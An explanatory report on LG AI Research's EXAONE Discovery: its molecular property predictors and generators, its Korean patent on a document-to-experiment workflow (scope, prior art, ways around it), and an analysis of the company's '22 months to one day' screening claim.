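A molecular graph shows which atoms are joined but leaves out most of the molecule's shape, which can determine whether a drug fits into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call a particular three-dimensional arrangement of a molecule's atoms a conformer. Calculating one accurately requires quantum mechanics, which takes too much computation to use when screening millions of molecules.

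Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *3D Denoisers are Good 2D Teachers*, use conformers only during training. LG presented this work at AAAI-25, an AI conference, in 2025. The method has three stages:

1. The software takes a stable conformer and moves every atom by a small random amount. A "teacher" network receives the disturbed conformer and learns to predict the movements. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual movements.
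2. A "student" network receives only the flat graph of the same molecule. It learns to produce the same vectors as the teacher, and its loss is the squared difference between the two.
3. The developers discard the teacher and train the student further on measured values of the property they want.

The first stage teaches the network some physics. The atoms in a stable conformer behave roughly as if springs held them in place, so a force pulls a displaced atom back towards its starting point. A network that can predict the displacement has learned to approximate that force. This training needs no measured properties, so LG could use a public collection of 3.7 million molecules with calculated conformers.

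The second stage compares the networks either by their average over all atoms or atom by atom. Cho and colleagues also tried two ways of combining atoms into a vector for the whole molecule, for four variants in total. The table shows the best variant for each dataset next to the best result from the same student network without the first two stages.

| Dataset | Measure | Without pretraining | With denoising distillation |
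|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | RMSE, lower is better | 1.049 | 0.928 |
| Boiling point | Average error, lower is better | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| Melting point | Average error, lower is better | 0.366 | 0.294 |
| Split between octanol and water (logP) | Average error, lower is better | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Toxicity, Tox21 | ROC-AUC, higher is better | 0.722 | 0.756 |
| Toxicity, ToxCast | ROC-AUC, higher is better | 0.633 | 0.648 |
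| Toxicity, ClinTox | ROC-AUC, higher is better | 0.683 | 0.676 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The method did better than no pretraining on 13 of the 14 datasets in the results, although Cho and colleagues write 11 of 12. Predictions of physical properties improved most. The toxicity results are much weaker, and pretraining did not help on ClinTox, which includes drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic. These results use the best of four variants, so they look somewhat better than they would for a chemist who had to choose one in advance. On solubility, one of the four did worse than no pretraining.

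Cho and colleagues also report large gains over 3DInfomax, an earlier way of using three-dimensional information. That comparison may overstate LG's advantage, because 3DInfomax often did worse than no pretraining, with a solubility error of 1.52. When LG switched to a type of network that 3DInfomax's developers had used, the two methods performed similarly on most properties.

With a tenth of the measurements, the student roughly matched the untrained network's results from the full set on 8 of the 14 datasets. This could be more useful to LG than a slightly lower error, since an affiliate might have only a few hundred measurements of an unusual property.

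### Generating and searching for candidates

A property predictor can rank an existing list of molecules, but the software also needs a way to generate new ones. LG AI Research's *Materials Intelligence Lab*, an undated page about the team behind these methods, mentions several such techniques. A variational autoencoder learns to compress known molecules into short lists of numbers and rebuild the molecules from them. It then turns new numbers drawn from the same range into new molecules. A generative adversarial network pairs one network that generates structures with another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. LG combines such generators with reinforcement learning to steer them towards molecules with the desired performance.

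The team also uses genetic algorithms, which imitate breeding. The software scores a group of molecules with a property predictor, keeps the best, changes or recombines them and scores the results. For example, in a search for an alcohol with a higher boiling point than ethanol, the software might add a carbon to ethanol to make 1-propanol, which boils at a higher temperature, then keep that change and build on it.

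In an application filed in March 2026, LG describes running the genetic algorithm on numbers instead of molecules. The software converts a request into a short list of numbers, samples variations, improves them with the genetic algorithm and expands the result into a form that a multi-property model can use. This probably makes the search smoother, since swapping pieces of a molecule at random often breaks the rules of bonding. The application also covers a "validity index", which measures how hard it is for the model to produce what the user asked for, and advice on making the request easier to meet. A chemist who asked for an unlikely combination of properties might learn which requirement to relax. All five of the application's inventors, including Yim, also worked on the ten-property version of GATE.

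LG's team chooses experiments using Bayesian optimisation, which weighs how good a candidate looks against how uncertain the model's prediction is. This fits the mix of precise and wider-ranging experiments that 김 described.

Besides its models for small molecules, LG has applied for patents on separate models for therapeutic proteins and for crystals. The protein model generates proteins by repeatedly adding and removing noise in an amino acid sequence. The crystal model combines a graph with a written description of the structure. It is unclear which of the techniques described here are in Universal Molecular Design, the design component that LG announced in 2023.

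### Predicting reactions and checking that a molecule can be made

A molecule with ideal properties is useful only if someone can make it. Reaction prediction estimates what a set of ingredients will produce. Given ethanol and acetic acid, a good model should predict ethyl acetate, a common solvent, with water as a by-product. Working backwards from a desired molecule to suitable ingredients is harder, because there may be many routes and each can have several steps.

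In one of LG's patent applications, the software combines the document reader with a model that predicts reactions. It extracts the contents of a paper, finds the part related to a user's question, passes that part to the reaction model and uses the model's output to write an answer. Another application describes a single model, trained on both text and molecular graphs, that can predict reactions, estimate properties and describe molecules in words.

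A third covers impurities. The software matches the ingredients against reaction templates, which are general patterns such as "an acid and an alcohol form an ester", and ranks the unwanted products that could result. If the ethanol in the example contained a little methanol, the same template would give methyl acetate as a possible impurity. This would be valuable for drugs and cosmetics, where a small amount of the wrong substance can make a product unusable. None of the abstracts gives an accuracy figure for the predictions.

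There is even less evidence for the check on ease of synthesis. According to LG AI Research, its models predict whether a molecule can be made "using only the structural information". This suggests that they give each molecule a quick score without planning a synthesis route. That is practical for millions of candidates, but a chemist would still have to work out how to make the molecule. If the models learned from molecules that people have already made, they may also favour familiar structures over the new ones that LG is looking for.

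### Three candidates, three filters

Suppose a cosmetics company needs an ingredient that dissolves in water to at least 0.1 moles per litre. It also wants an ease-of-synthesis score of at least 0.5 out of 1 and a predicted chance of toxicity of no more than 0.3. The software proposes three molecules. The figures are invented:

| Candidate | Solubility, moles per litre | Ease of synthesis | Chance of toxicity | Result |
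|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Rejected, too hard to make |
| m2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Rejected, possibly toxic |
| m3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.10 | Passes |

The company would make m3 first, although it has the lowest predicted solubility. Solubility predictions are typically off by a factor of about eight, because the ESOL error of 0.928 is on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten. If the errors are evenly spread around the true value, m3 has about a 57% chance of reaching 0.1 moles per litre, and m1 has about a 92% chance.

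The rejection of m2 is also questionable. A toxicity model with an ROC-AUC of around 0.76, as on Tox21, ranks a harmless molecule as more toxic than a toxic one about a quarter of the time. Since m2 is easy to make and probably dissolves well, a laboratory test might be worth the money. Strict cut-offs are convenient for long lists, but for molecules near the cut-offs, a chemist would do better to consider all three numbers together.

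### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar molecules

A model learns patterns from its training molecules, and those patterns may not hold for other molecules. A model trained on ordinary hydrocarbons, for example, would learn that heavier molecules boil at higher temperatures. Perfluorohexane, which is hexane with every hydrogen replaced by fluorine, is about four times as heavy as hexane but boils at 57 °C, compared with 69 °C for hexane. A model trained without fluorine compounds would probably get this badly wrong, and nothing in its output would reveal the error. GATE's head, for instance, returns a single number with no margin of error.

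Ko names unfamiliar molecules as one of the two basic problems in LG's materials work, along with scarce data. GATE's two splits give some idea of its size. Each cell below shows the error on the random split, then on the scaffold split:

| Property predicted | Helper in GATE | One property at a time | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature | Boiling point | 0.25 / 1.44 | 0.17 / 0.39 |
| Polarity of a dissolved molecule (Abraham S) | Boiling point | 0.51 / 1.28 | 0.46 / 1.05 |
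| Collision cross section | Kovats index | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.53 |
| Density | logP | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Heat of vaporisation | Boiling point | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.48 |

For critical temperature, the single-property model's error rose from about 31 kelvin to about 175, which is worse than guessing the average. GATE's error was only about 47 kelvin, which is the best evidence that learning from other properties helps with new structures. On the polarity measure, however, GATE's error also rose above 1. Over all 23 pairs, moving to unfamiliar cores raised the average error by 13% for GATE and 25% for single-property training.

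For heat of vaporisation, however, errors are lower on the scaffold split, which is supposed to be harder. Ko and colleagues do not explain this. The test set has only about 105 molecules, so the scaffold split may have put easier ones in it by chance.

Denoising distillation has a similar weakness. The molecular graphs in its pretraining data average 14 atoms. It still worked on datasets averaging up to 27 atoms, but the gains were small on two averaging about 34, a size that many drugs reach or exceed. Cho and colleagues suspect the size difference is the cause.

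Searching for the best molecule makes the problem worse. A genetic algorithm keeps whatever the predictor scores highly, including molecules that score well only because the predictor is wrong about them. Similarly, when software ranks a very long list, such as the 40 million substances in LG's cosmetics example, some will reach the top because of prediction errors. The remedy is to make and measure a few of the top candidates, then retrain the model on the results, as LG Chem was already doing in 2020.

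## What does the patent cover, and could competitors work around it?

Korean patent No. 10-2869378 covers a sequence of steps, regardless of which AI models carry them out. LG told Asia Business Daily and Financial News that the software extracts molecular structures from unstructured documents and gives each one a number. It then predicts which label a researcher's question refers to, designs experiments and predicts new substances. LG says the claims cover both methods and systems, which probably means that some describe the procedure and others describe a computer set up to carry it out.

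That summary comes from LG, which owns the patent. The news reports paraphrase the claims without quoting any, and a single word in a claim can decide whether a rival's product infringes. The reports also omit the patent's title, inventors and filing date. Any conclusion about the patent's reach therefore assumes that LG described it accurately.

### When LG obtained the patent

Judging by its number, LG's patent appears to have been registered several months before the February 2026 announcement. Korea numbers patents roughly in the order it grants them. *METHOD AND APPARATUS FOR GENERATING CHEMICAL STRUCTURE* (권, 강 and colleagues, 2026), a Korean patent on a molecule generator that belongs to Samsung Electronics and Sungkyunkwan University, was published on 8 May 2026 as No. 10-2963337, which is 93,959 higher than LG's. Another Korean patent, *Method* (2026), was published four days earlier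 as No. 10-2962304, so Samsung's number was normal for that week.

Korea has recently granted roughly 130,000 to 145,000 patents a year. At that rate, 94,000 patent numbers take about eight months to issue, which would put LG's registration in August or September 2025. The pace varies, so this estimate could easily be off by a month or two. But the patent office would have needed to work at more than twice its usual speed for LG's registration to fall in late January 2026.

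### One question about m3 and m5

Suppose a fragrance chemist opens a scanned paper with seven molecules drawn on one page. One is benzyl alcohol, which the software writes in SMILES as OCc1ccccc1. The lower-case letters are carbon atoms in a benzene ring, and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. Another is acetic acid, CC(=O)O. The chemist asks, "What would I get by heating m3 with m5 and a little sulphuric acid?"

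| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the drawings and converts each to a structure | Seven structures |
| Label | Gives each structure a number and stores the pair | m3 = OCc1ccccc1, m5 = CC(=O)O |
| Match | Works out which molecules the question is about | m3 and m5 |
| Predict | Looks up both structures and passes them to a reaction model | CC(=O)OCc1ccccc1 |
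| Answer | Replies in ordinary language | Benzyl acetate, which smells of jasmine, and water |

The matching step is trivial here because the chemist typed the labels. It is harder if the chemist asks about "the alcohol in the top row", because the software then has to connect that description to m3. LG uses the word "predict" for this step, which suggests that an AI model makes the connection and that the claim is meant to cover such indirect questions too. The wording could also mean that the model answers with a label, for example when a chemist asks which of the seven molecules dissolves best in water.

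The labels save researchers some typing and may also make the software more reliable. A language model that has to copy a long SMILES string into its next step can drop a character and change the molecule. If it only has to write "m3", ordinary software can fetch the exact string. LG has not made this argument publicly, but it would help the company answer a claim that the labels serve no technical purpose.

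The labels can also hide reading errors. If the reader misses one carbon and records benzyl alcohol as phenol, m3 still points to the right drawing on the screen, but the reaction model receives the wrong molecule. The answer would then be phenyl acetate, and nothing in the conversation would look wrong unless the software also showed the chemist the structure it had stored.

LG's sequence has more steps than this example. After learning about benzyl acetate, the chemist might ask for a similar molecule that evaporates more slowly, and the software would propose candidates and an experiment to test them. How easily competitors can avoid infringing depends heavily on whether the claim requires those later steps. A patent's dependent claims add details to its independent claims, which stand alone. If LG put experiment design only in a dependent claim, a rival could infringe the patent without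 offering experiment design.

### A similar application in the United States

LG's pending US application for combining its document reader with a reaction model is No. 19/452,744, "Answer generation method and system". According to IPQwery, it was filed on 19 January 2026 and published on 21 May 2026. The inventors are Rodrigo Hormazabal, Paul Bertens and Sehui Han. Hormazabal was the lead author of *CEDe*, LG's 2022 work on reading molecular drawings, and Han is an inventor on LG's applications for GATE and denoising distillation.

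Its abstract resembles LG's description of the Korean patent, with some differences:

| Step | Korean patent, as LG describes it | US abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Molecular structures from unstructured documents | "Content" from a document, which the system stores in memory |
| Labels | A number for each structure | Not mentioned |
| Question | The software predicts a label from it | The software finds the content related to it |
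| Prediction | New substances | Output from a chemical reaction model |
| Experiment design | Included | Not mentioned |
| Result | Results for the researcher | An answer to the question |

Patents on the same invention in different countries form a family and normally share a priority date, the date of the first application. IPQwery lists no priority data for the US application and no Korean patents at all, so its records don't show whether the US and Korean filings are in the same family. They probably are, because their subjects overlap, but LG could also have filed separate applications on related parts of one product, as large companies often do.

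The US dates narrow down when LG first applied. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date it claims, known as the priority date, but it published this one only four months after the US filing. Unless LG asked for early publication, the priority date must be no later than November 2024. If LG started with an international application, it generally had 30 months from the priority date to continue in the United States, so that date would be no earlier than 19 July 2023.

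That was the day LG launched EXAONE Discovery. A company planning to show an invention publicly has good reason to file first, and many wait until the deadline before paying for foreign applications. LG seems to have waited this way with related work. It filed its US application on denoising distillation in December 2025, two years after Cho and colleagues described the method. American law generally gives inventors only one year to file after they publish, so LG must have relied on an earlier filing.

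A July 2023 priority date would also fit a Korean registration about two years later, which is a normal wait. But this is still a guess, because any date up to November 2024 would fit the American rules too. If the two applications are unrelated, the Korean patent could have a different priority date.

The US application may still face a problem that the Korean patent has already overcome. American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and examiners often object to software claims that describe a result without explaining how to get it. IPAuthor, a service that tracks US patent examination, reproduces one such objection to another applicant's claims on composition and property data. The examiner said the applicant had claimed an operation without identifying or explaining the algorithm, and cited *Clarilogic v. FormFree*, a 2017 case in which an appeals court objected to claims on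 collecting information, analysing it and producing reports.

LG's abstract is open to a similar objection because it refers to a "pre-trained chemical reaction prediction model" without saying how the model works. The full claims may be more specific. LG could add details during examination, but each one would give competitors another way to avoid the patent.

Korea has a somewhat easier test for software. Its patent office generally accepts a program if the application shows concretely how hardware carries out the processing. A Korean grant is therefore weak evidence that LG will get equally broad claims in the United States.

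### Does every AI co-scientist need LG's licence?

LG claims very broad rights under the patent. An LG representative told Financial News that anyone who wants a system in which researchers question an AI colleague and check the results must sign a licence agreement with LG AI Research. Asia Business Daily reports that LG applies this requirement to "any system" that lets researchers query an AI co-scientist in natural language. The English reports call the patent a "blocking" or "bottleneck" patent, meaning one that others in the field cannot easily work around.

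Patent law does not support this if LG has described its claims correctly. To infringe a claim, a product or method generally must include every element of it. If a claim lists extraction, labels, matching, experiment design and prediction, a system with only four of the five falls outside it. Answering questions in natural language is one part of LG's sequence, and many assistants do it without extracting or labelling molecules.

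LG's own argument also implies that at least some AI assistants need no licence. LG says that competitors with equally good AI models would still be at a disadvantage because their researchers would have to enter or connect structures by hand. This assumes that competitors may lawfully offer such a system. A chemist who pastes in a SMILES string and asks about it is entering a structure by hand, but is also querying an AI assistant in natural language.

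The table applies the rule to several possible products, assuming that the main claim requires the whole sequence LG described.

| Rival product | What it leaves out | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant for which chemists type or draw each molecule | Extraction from documents | Outside the claim |
| A reader that fills a searchable database | Questions and predictions | Outside the claim |
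| An assistant that reads papers and calls the molecules "A" and "B" | Nothing important | Probably infringes |
| An assistant that lets chemists click on a drawing | Visible labels | Unclear |
| An assistant that reads papers and predicts properties only | Experiment design and new substances | Outside, unless a shorter claim covers it |
| A general AI model that looks at the page and answers directly | Separate extraction and labels | Unclear |

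Renaming the labels would probably not avoid infringement, because Korean courts also recognise infringement by equivalents. A substitute can infringe if it solves the problem on the same principle, has practically the same effect and would have been easy for a specialist to think of. But a patent owner cannot use this rule to recover something it gave up to obtain the patent, or to cover technology that was already public.

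Clicking on a drawing, which Discovery also allows, is a harder case. Even without a visible label, the competitor's software would need some internal record of which molecule the chemist selected. LG could argue that this record is an identifier. The competitor could reply that the claim requires the software to predict a label from a question, which it doesn't need to do when the chemist clicks on the molecule.

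General AI models may be the most promising way around the patent. Such a model may answer a question about a page without producing a separate list of structures or storing any labels. LG would have to show that something inside the model amounted to extraction and labelling, which would be difficult. The main obstacle for competitors is accuracy. The general models that Yang and colleagues tested misread most of the difficult drawings, although newer ones may do better.

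Competitors could also split the work between companies. One could extract and number the molecules, then sell the data to another whose assistant answers questions about them, so that neither carries out the full sequence alone. LG might still argue that they were acting together, or that one supplied something useful only for infringement, so two partners with a close contract would be taking a risk. A company that bought a general chemical database would be safer.

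Whether manual entry is a practical way around LG's patent depends on the number of molecules. A chemist can enter two by hand in about a minute, but entering hundreds of drawings from another patent would remove most of the benefit of having an assistant. For jobs that large, LG's patent would be a real obstacle if the competitor could find no other automatic method.

A competitor in Korea can, without waiting for a lawsuit, ask the Intellectual Property Trial and Appeal Board, part of the patent office, to confirm that its product falls outside the patent. The board compares a precise description of the product with the patent's claims.

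### Where and against whom it applies

A Korean patent is enforceable only in Korea. LG could use it to stop a company from selling an infringing system to a Korean battery maker, or to stop the battery maker from using one. LG could not use the patent against a laboratory in Boston running the same software on American servers.

Cloud services make it less clear where the patent applies. A chemist in Seoul might upload a paper to a server in the United States that extracts the molecules and makes the predictions. The company running the server could argue that most of the steps took place outside Korea, and LG could answer that the customer and the benefit were in Korea. In 2025, Japan's Supreme Court accepted an argument like LG's in a dispute between the video companies Dwango and FC2, but Korean courts do not have to follow that ruling.

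Korean patents also apply only to business use, with an exception for research and experiments. That exception probably doesn't cover every chemist who uses an AI assistant. Such exceptions are usually meant to let people study or improve the patented invention itself, and a cosmetics company using an assistant to find ingredients would be using the invention as a tool. University laboratories may have a better argument, but LG would have little to gain from suing them.

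LG needs a patent in each additional country where it wants to stop competitors. 황 (2026) reports in *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상* that LG AI Research had applied for 1,131 patents since 2020, 537 in Korea and 594 abroad. The applications cover every kind of AI, and the total does not show how many became patents or how many concern Discovery.

IPQwery's status labels can make LG's foreign position look stronger than it is. Of the 231 LG entries, it marks 147 as "Registered / In Force" and 84 as pending. The 147 are international applications, which only preserve the option to apply in individual countries, and the 84 are US applications. None of the 231 is therefore a granted patent that LG could enforce.

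Some of those international applications could eventually reinforce the Korean patent. Two from November 2025 cover "document understanding" and are officially classified under chemical structures and reactions. Ahra Jo and Yeonsik Jo are inventors on both, and Sehyun Chun and Jiye Kim, who also worked on MolMole, are inventors on one. A third, from December 2025, describes merging similar molecules into one graph and tagging each atom with the molecule it came from. If LG obtained patents on these, a competitor that avoided the question-and-label sequence might still infringe them by the way it reads or stores molecules.

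### How a competitor could have the patent cancelled

Under Korean law, anyone can use a simple procedure to seek cancellation of a patent on the basis of earlier publications, until six months after the office publishes the registration. LG had completed the registration by 3 February 2026, so that period has almost certainly ended. If the estimate from the patent number is right, more than half of the period had passed when most competitors first heard of the patent.

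A competitor's remaining route is an invalidation trial before the same board that rules on a patent's scope. The challenger must have an interest in the outcome, as a company in the same business normally has. The challenger can argue that the invention was not new, that a specialist would have found it obvious, or that the application did not explain it well enough. The losing side can appeal to the IP High Court and then to the Supreme Court. If the challenge succeeds, the law generally treats the patent as if it had never existed.

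LG could respond by narrowing its claims. For example, it might specify exactly how the software predicts a label, to distinguish its method from older systems. This could save the patent but would also make the patent easier to work around. A company that LG sued could also argue in its defence that the patent is invalid, since Korean courts can refuse to enforce a patent that is clearly invalid.

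The argument would start with the priority date. A publication from before that date counts against novelty only if it discloses everything in the claim. But a challenger may combine several earlier publications to show that the invention was obvious, if a specialist would have had reason to combine them.

LG's own publicity could count against its patent. KED Global, a Korean business news service, reported on LG's document reader in December 2022, and the 2023 launch disclosed much of the later sequence. Korea gives applicants a one-year grace period for their own disclosures if they claim it properly, so a filing in July 2023 could be protected against both. A filing after July 2024 would not be protected against the launch disclosures. Europe has no comparable general grace period, so the same publicity could do more damage there.

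### Earlier chemistry assistants

Researchers had built systems that answer chemical questions in ordinary language well before LG launched Discovery. *Question Answering System for Chemistry*, a 2021 paper from the University of Cambridge, describes one that searches a structured collection of chemical facts. Its developers generated 432,989 questions of 11 types to train one model to recognise the type of question and another to pick out the names in it.

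The second model identifies the substance a question is about, which is similar to LG's matching step. The Cambridge system answered some types of question better than Google or WolframAlpha. It worked from existing data, while LG's sequence begins with drawings in documents.

In April 2023, two research groups published assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. ChemCrow, from EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Rochester, gives the model tools to convert a compound's name into SMILES, search the literature, predict a reaction and plan a synthesis. Its developers used it to make an insect repellent and three catalysts in a robotic laboratory. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, searches the web and technical manuals, designs experiments and writes the code to run them on laboratory equipment.

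KAIST, a South Korean university, followed in August 2023 with ChatMOF, which answers questions about metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms and carbon-based connectors. ChatMOF can look up a material, predict its properties or generate a new structure to meet a request. PatentFinder, which appeared in December 2024, uses several AI agents to check whether a molecule falls within a patent's claims.

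| System | First public | What it shares with LG's sequence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Question Answering System for Chemistry* | 2021 | Questions in ordinary language, matching them to substances | Extraction from drawings, new substances |
| ChemCrow | April 2023 | Questions, reaction prediction, planning | Extraction from drawings, labels |
| Coscientist | April 2023 | Questions, experiment design | Extraction from drawings, labels |
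| ChatMOF | August 2023 | Questions, property prediction, new structures | Extraction from drawings, labels |
| PatentFinder | December 2024 | Analysis of patents and molecules together | Experiment design, new substances |

If LG's priority date is 19 July 2023, the Cambridge system, ChemCrow and Coscientist count as prior art, but ChatMOF was published about two weeks too late. If LG first applied in 2024, ChatMOF counts too. PatentFinder is probably too late in either case, and would count only if LG filed in 2025 and obtained the patent unusually quickly.

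None of the five appears to contain the whole sequence, so LG has a good answer to a challenge on novelty. A challenge on obviousness would be stronger. ChemCrow was a language model designed to call separate tools, and OCSR programs already existed. A challenger could argue that a specialist who wanted ChemCrow to work with papers would simply have added one of these programs.

Giving each molecule a short label was hardly new either. Chemists have long numbered the compounds in their papers, writing "3a" in place of a long name. CAS, the American chemical information service, has assigned registry numbers to substances from the literature since 1965 (ethanol is 64-17-5). In October 2023, a team led by Microsoft researchers published Set-of-Mark prompting, which places numbers on the parts of an image so that an AI model can refer to them. This is close to LG's use of "m3", but it would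 count as prior art only if LG's priority date were later.

LG could reply that each of these supplies one piece of the invention and that combining them is obvious only in hindsight. Compound numbers in papers are for human readers, and CAS relied on people to identify the substances. LG's software creates the label itself and uses it to connect a drawing, a question and a prediction. The Korean patent office granted the patent, so its examiner must have found some version of this argument convincing. But examiners have limited time, and a competitor facing a large licence fee would search much harder for prior art.

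These older systems also weaken LG's licensing statement. A claim covering every assistant that answers researchers' questions would also cover ChemCrow, so it would be invalid if ChemCrow came first. LG therefore has to rely on features ChemCrow lacked, especially the extraction and labels, and competitors can avoid the patent by leaving those out.

### Why LG might still want a patent on the workflow

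The patent could be useful even if it is much narrower than LG suggests. AI models become outdated quickly, so a patent on one network may be worthless after a few years. LG has already published several different methods for reading molecules and predicting their properties. But a claim on the workflow would still apply if LG or a competitor replaced every model in it. A Korean patent lasts 20 years from filing, so this one could remain in force until 2043 or 2044 if LG filed in 2023 or 2024.

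Infringement would also be relatively easy to spot, because anyone with a demonstration account could see whether an assistant extracts molecules from a PDF, lets users ask about them by label, and designs experiments. By contrast, LG usually couldn't tell from the outside how a competitor had trained a property predictor, because the evidence would be on the competitor's servers.

Samsung's patent, by 권 and colleagues, differs from LG's in claiming a particular way of generating molecules, in which an encoder compresses a description of one structure and a decoder produces a description of a new one. A competitor could avoid Samsung's patent by using a different kind of generator, but that change would not affect whether LG's patent covers its system.

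The two kinds of patent can also overlap. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't let the owner use technology that someone else has patented. LG's materials team works with variational autoencoders, which also have an encoder and a decoder. If Discovery used a generator covered by Samsung's 18 claims, LG would need Samsung's permission despite having its own patent. There is no evidence that Discovery uses one. Large technology companies collect patents and exchange licences partly because of situations like this, and LG's patent might be worth more in such a negotiation than in court.

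Small Korean companies may be more affected than Samsung or Google. A start-up that offers an assistant for reading chemical patents could probably design around the claims, but it would need a legal opinion and might have to make its product less convenient. Some start-ups would rather pay for a licence or choose another market. LG's broad statement may discourage them even if a court would never accept it.

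LG has not announced any licensee. Elsevier uses LG's molecule reader in Reaxys, but 박 describes this as a collaboration to build data and mentions no patent licence. 황, who reported LG's patent totals in November 2026, mentions no licence, challenge or lawsuit involving this patent. So no court is known to have tested the patent or LG's interpretation of it.

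## What does "22 months to one day" measure?

LG's figure measures how long it took to screen candidate molecules for cosmetics, one step in developing a new ingredient. In February 2026 LG said that EXAONE Discovery had reviewed more than 40 million substances in one day, and that this review had previously taken 22 months. The software checked whether each substance would have the properties a cosmetic needs, be easy to synthesise and not generate harmful substances.

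LG's description of the check for harmful substances is vague. The check could cover by-products of the synthesis, substances the ingredient breaks down into on the skin, or, more loosely, the toxicity of the ingredient itself. Checking for by-products requires a model that predicts reactions, while checking for toxicity requires one that predicts properties. LG did not specify which it used.

### Had anyone synthesised the 40 million substances?

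The English reports differ on whether the substances had already been synthesized. Asia Business Daily wrote of "more than 40 million synthesized substances", as if they already existed. Financial News wrote that LG evaluated whether "the synthesized results would have" the right properties, which suggests the synthesis was still to come. Both articles are English versions of Korean newspaper stories about the same announcement, so the difference probably arose in translation.

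Financial News must be right, because LG could not have made 40 million substances in the laboratory. Its 2023 baseline was more than 10,000 trial syntheses in 40 months, or about 250 a month, and at that pace 40 million would take more than 13,000 years. LG would also have little reason to predict whether a substance is easy to make if it had already made it.

Korean coverage of LG's September 2026 event fits this reading. 황 wrote that LG had "reviewed" (검토) a list of "candidate substances" (후보 물질), and neither term implies that anyone had made the substances.

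### The arithmetic

Reviewing 40 million substances in one day means processing about 460 every second. Property predictors of the kind LG has published are small networks, and a company can run many copies at once. Ten graphics processors would each need to handle about 46 molecules a second. The one-day figure is therefore easy to believe, and plenty of other companies could match it with their own models.

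The 22 months are harder to explain. Over about 670 days, the old review would have covered about 60,000 substances a day, or one every 1.4 seconds, day and night. No team of chemists could have made or even read about molecules that quickly.

### What could have taken 22 months?

LG says the old review took 22 months, but has not disclosed who did it, what method they used or how many molecules they covered. LG may have estimated the figure, so it is unclear whether anyone carried out a 22-month review.

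The 22-month figure may refer to a slower computer method. Suppose LG had been using physics-based simulations that took ten minutes per molecule on one processor. About 420 processors, a number within reach of a large chemicals group, could then have handled 60,000 molecules a day. LG would be comparing one computer method with another, and a speed-up of about 670 times would be a fair description. The new predictions might still be less accurate than the simulations they replaced.

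LG could also have calculated the figure by multiplication, without running an older program for 22 months. If that program needed 1.4 seconds per molecule on a single machine, 40 million molecules would take about 22 months. This kind of estimate is legitimate, but it depends heavily on the number of machines assumed. With 20 machines, the same program would have finished in about a month.

The 22 months could instead be the length of an ordinary laboratory project. At 250 syntheses a month, chemists would make about 5,500 molecules in that time. LG would then be comparing measurements on a few thousand real substances with predictions for 40 million hypothetical ones. The software would still have screened far more molecules, but it would not have done the chemists' work in a day, because a measurement is much stronger evidence than a prediction.

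### 40 million or 420,000?

LG's later figures make it more likely that "22 months to one day" refers to the laboratory project. In July 2026 LG AI Research said AI had screened more than 420,000 candidate compounds in one day to find Rhamsydil, a hair-loss care ingredient it developed with LG Household & Health Care. The Investor (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Exaone Innovation Cases at the World’s Leading Machine Learning Conference* (2026) repeated the number, but none of the three sources mentioned 22 months.

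The 22-month figure appeared again in September, when Nam (2026) reported in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that screening 420,000 candidates had cut a discovery process that "typically takes 22 months" to a single day. LG had thus given the same time saving for two lists, one about a hundred times longer than the other.

| Date | What LG's software examined | Time before | Time with AI | What the time covers |
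|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | No count of candidates | 40 months | 5 months (forecast) | Research and development |
| February 2026 | More than 40 million substances | 22 months | 1 day | Review of cosmetic ingredients |
| July 2026 | More than 420,000 compounds | Not given | 1 day | Screening for Rhamsydil |
| September 2026 | 420,000 substances | 22 months | 1 day | Discovery of Rhamsydil |

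LG does not seem to have publicised a count or a duration in 2025. When the head of LG AI Research spoke at an electronics show that October, Asia Business Daily reported that LG Household & Health Care was using EXAONE to discover cosmetic ingredients, but gave no figures for it.

The February and September claims probably describe the same project. Both involve a cosmetic ingredient, a one-day screen and a 22-month baseline, and in February LG Household & Health Care was already preparing products with substances from the platform. But the February reports do not name Rhamsydil, so LG could have run two screens and used 22 months as a typical baseline for both.

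If it was one project, several explanations could reconcile the counts. The software might have started with 40 million structures and used a quick filter to reduce them to 420,000 for closer study. It might instead have made about a hundred predictions for each of 420,000 molecules, and someone then counted the predictions as substances. The difference could also be a simple slip, because Korean counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. In those units, 420,000 is 42 and 42 million ("more than 40 million") is 4,200. LG has not explained the difference, and nothing published so far favours any of these explanations over the others.

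What the 22-month baseline could be depends on the number of molecules. Ten chemists working normal hours for 22 months would have about five minutes for each of 420,000 molecules, which makes a quick check of structures against a database tedious but just about possible. With 40 million molecules, they would have about three seconds for each.

At 460 molecules a second, the software would screen 420,000 molecules in about 15 minutes. If the screen took a day, LG must have used much slower calculations, or the day included other work such as setting up the search and reviewing the results. "One day" may also be a round number.

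The simplest explanation is that 22 months is roughly how long LG Household & Health Care expects a conventional search for an ingredient to take, however many molecules are on the list. That would explain why the baseline stayed at 22 months when the count fell by 99%. It also fits Nam's phrase "typically takes" better than a record of one particular review would. If so, dividing 40 million by 22 months is meaningless, because nobody reviewed 40 million substances with conventional methods.

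### From a list of candidates to a product

The one-day screen ended with a list of predictions, even if the old search ended with a tested ingredient. Chemists then had to make the selected molecules and measure them, and the company had to test for safety and for an effect on hair. After that, the company has to develop a formula that stays stable in the bottle, find a way to manufacture the ingredient in bulk and, for a product sold in Korea as relieving hair loss, go through a review by the food and drug ministry.

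These steps take much longer than a day. LG AI Research was still preparing Rhamsydil for sale in July 2026, five months after the patent announcement, although Asia Business Daily described it that week as already "commercialized". LG has not published the date of the screen, so the time from screening to sale is unknown.

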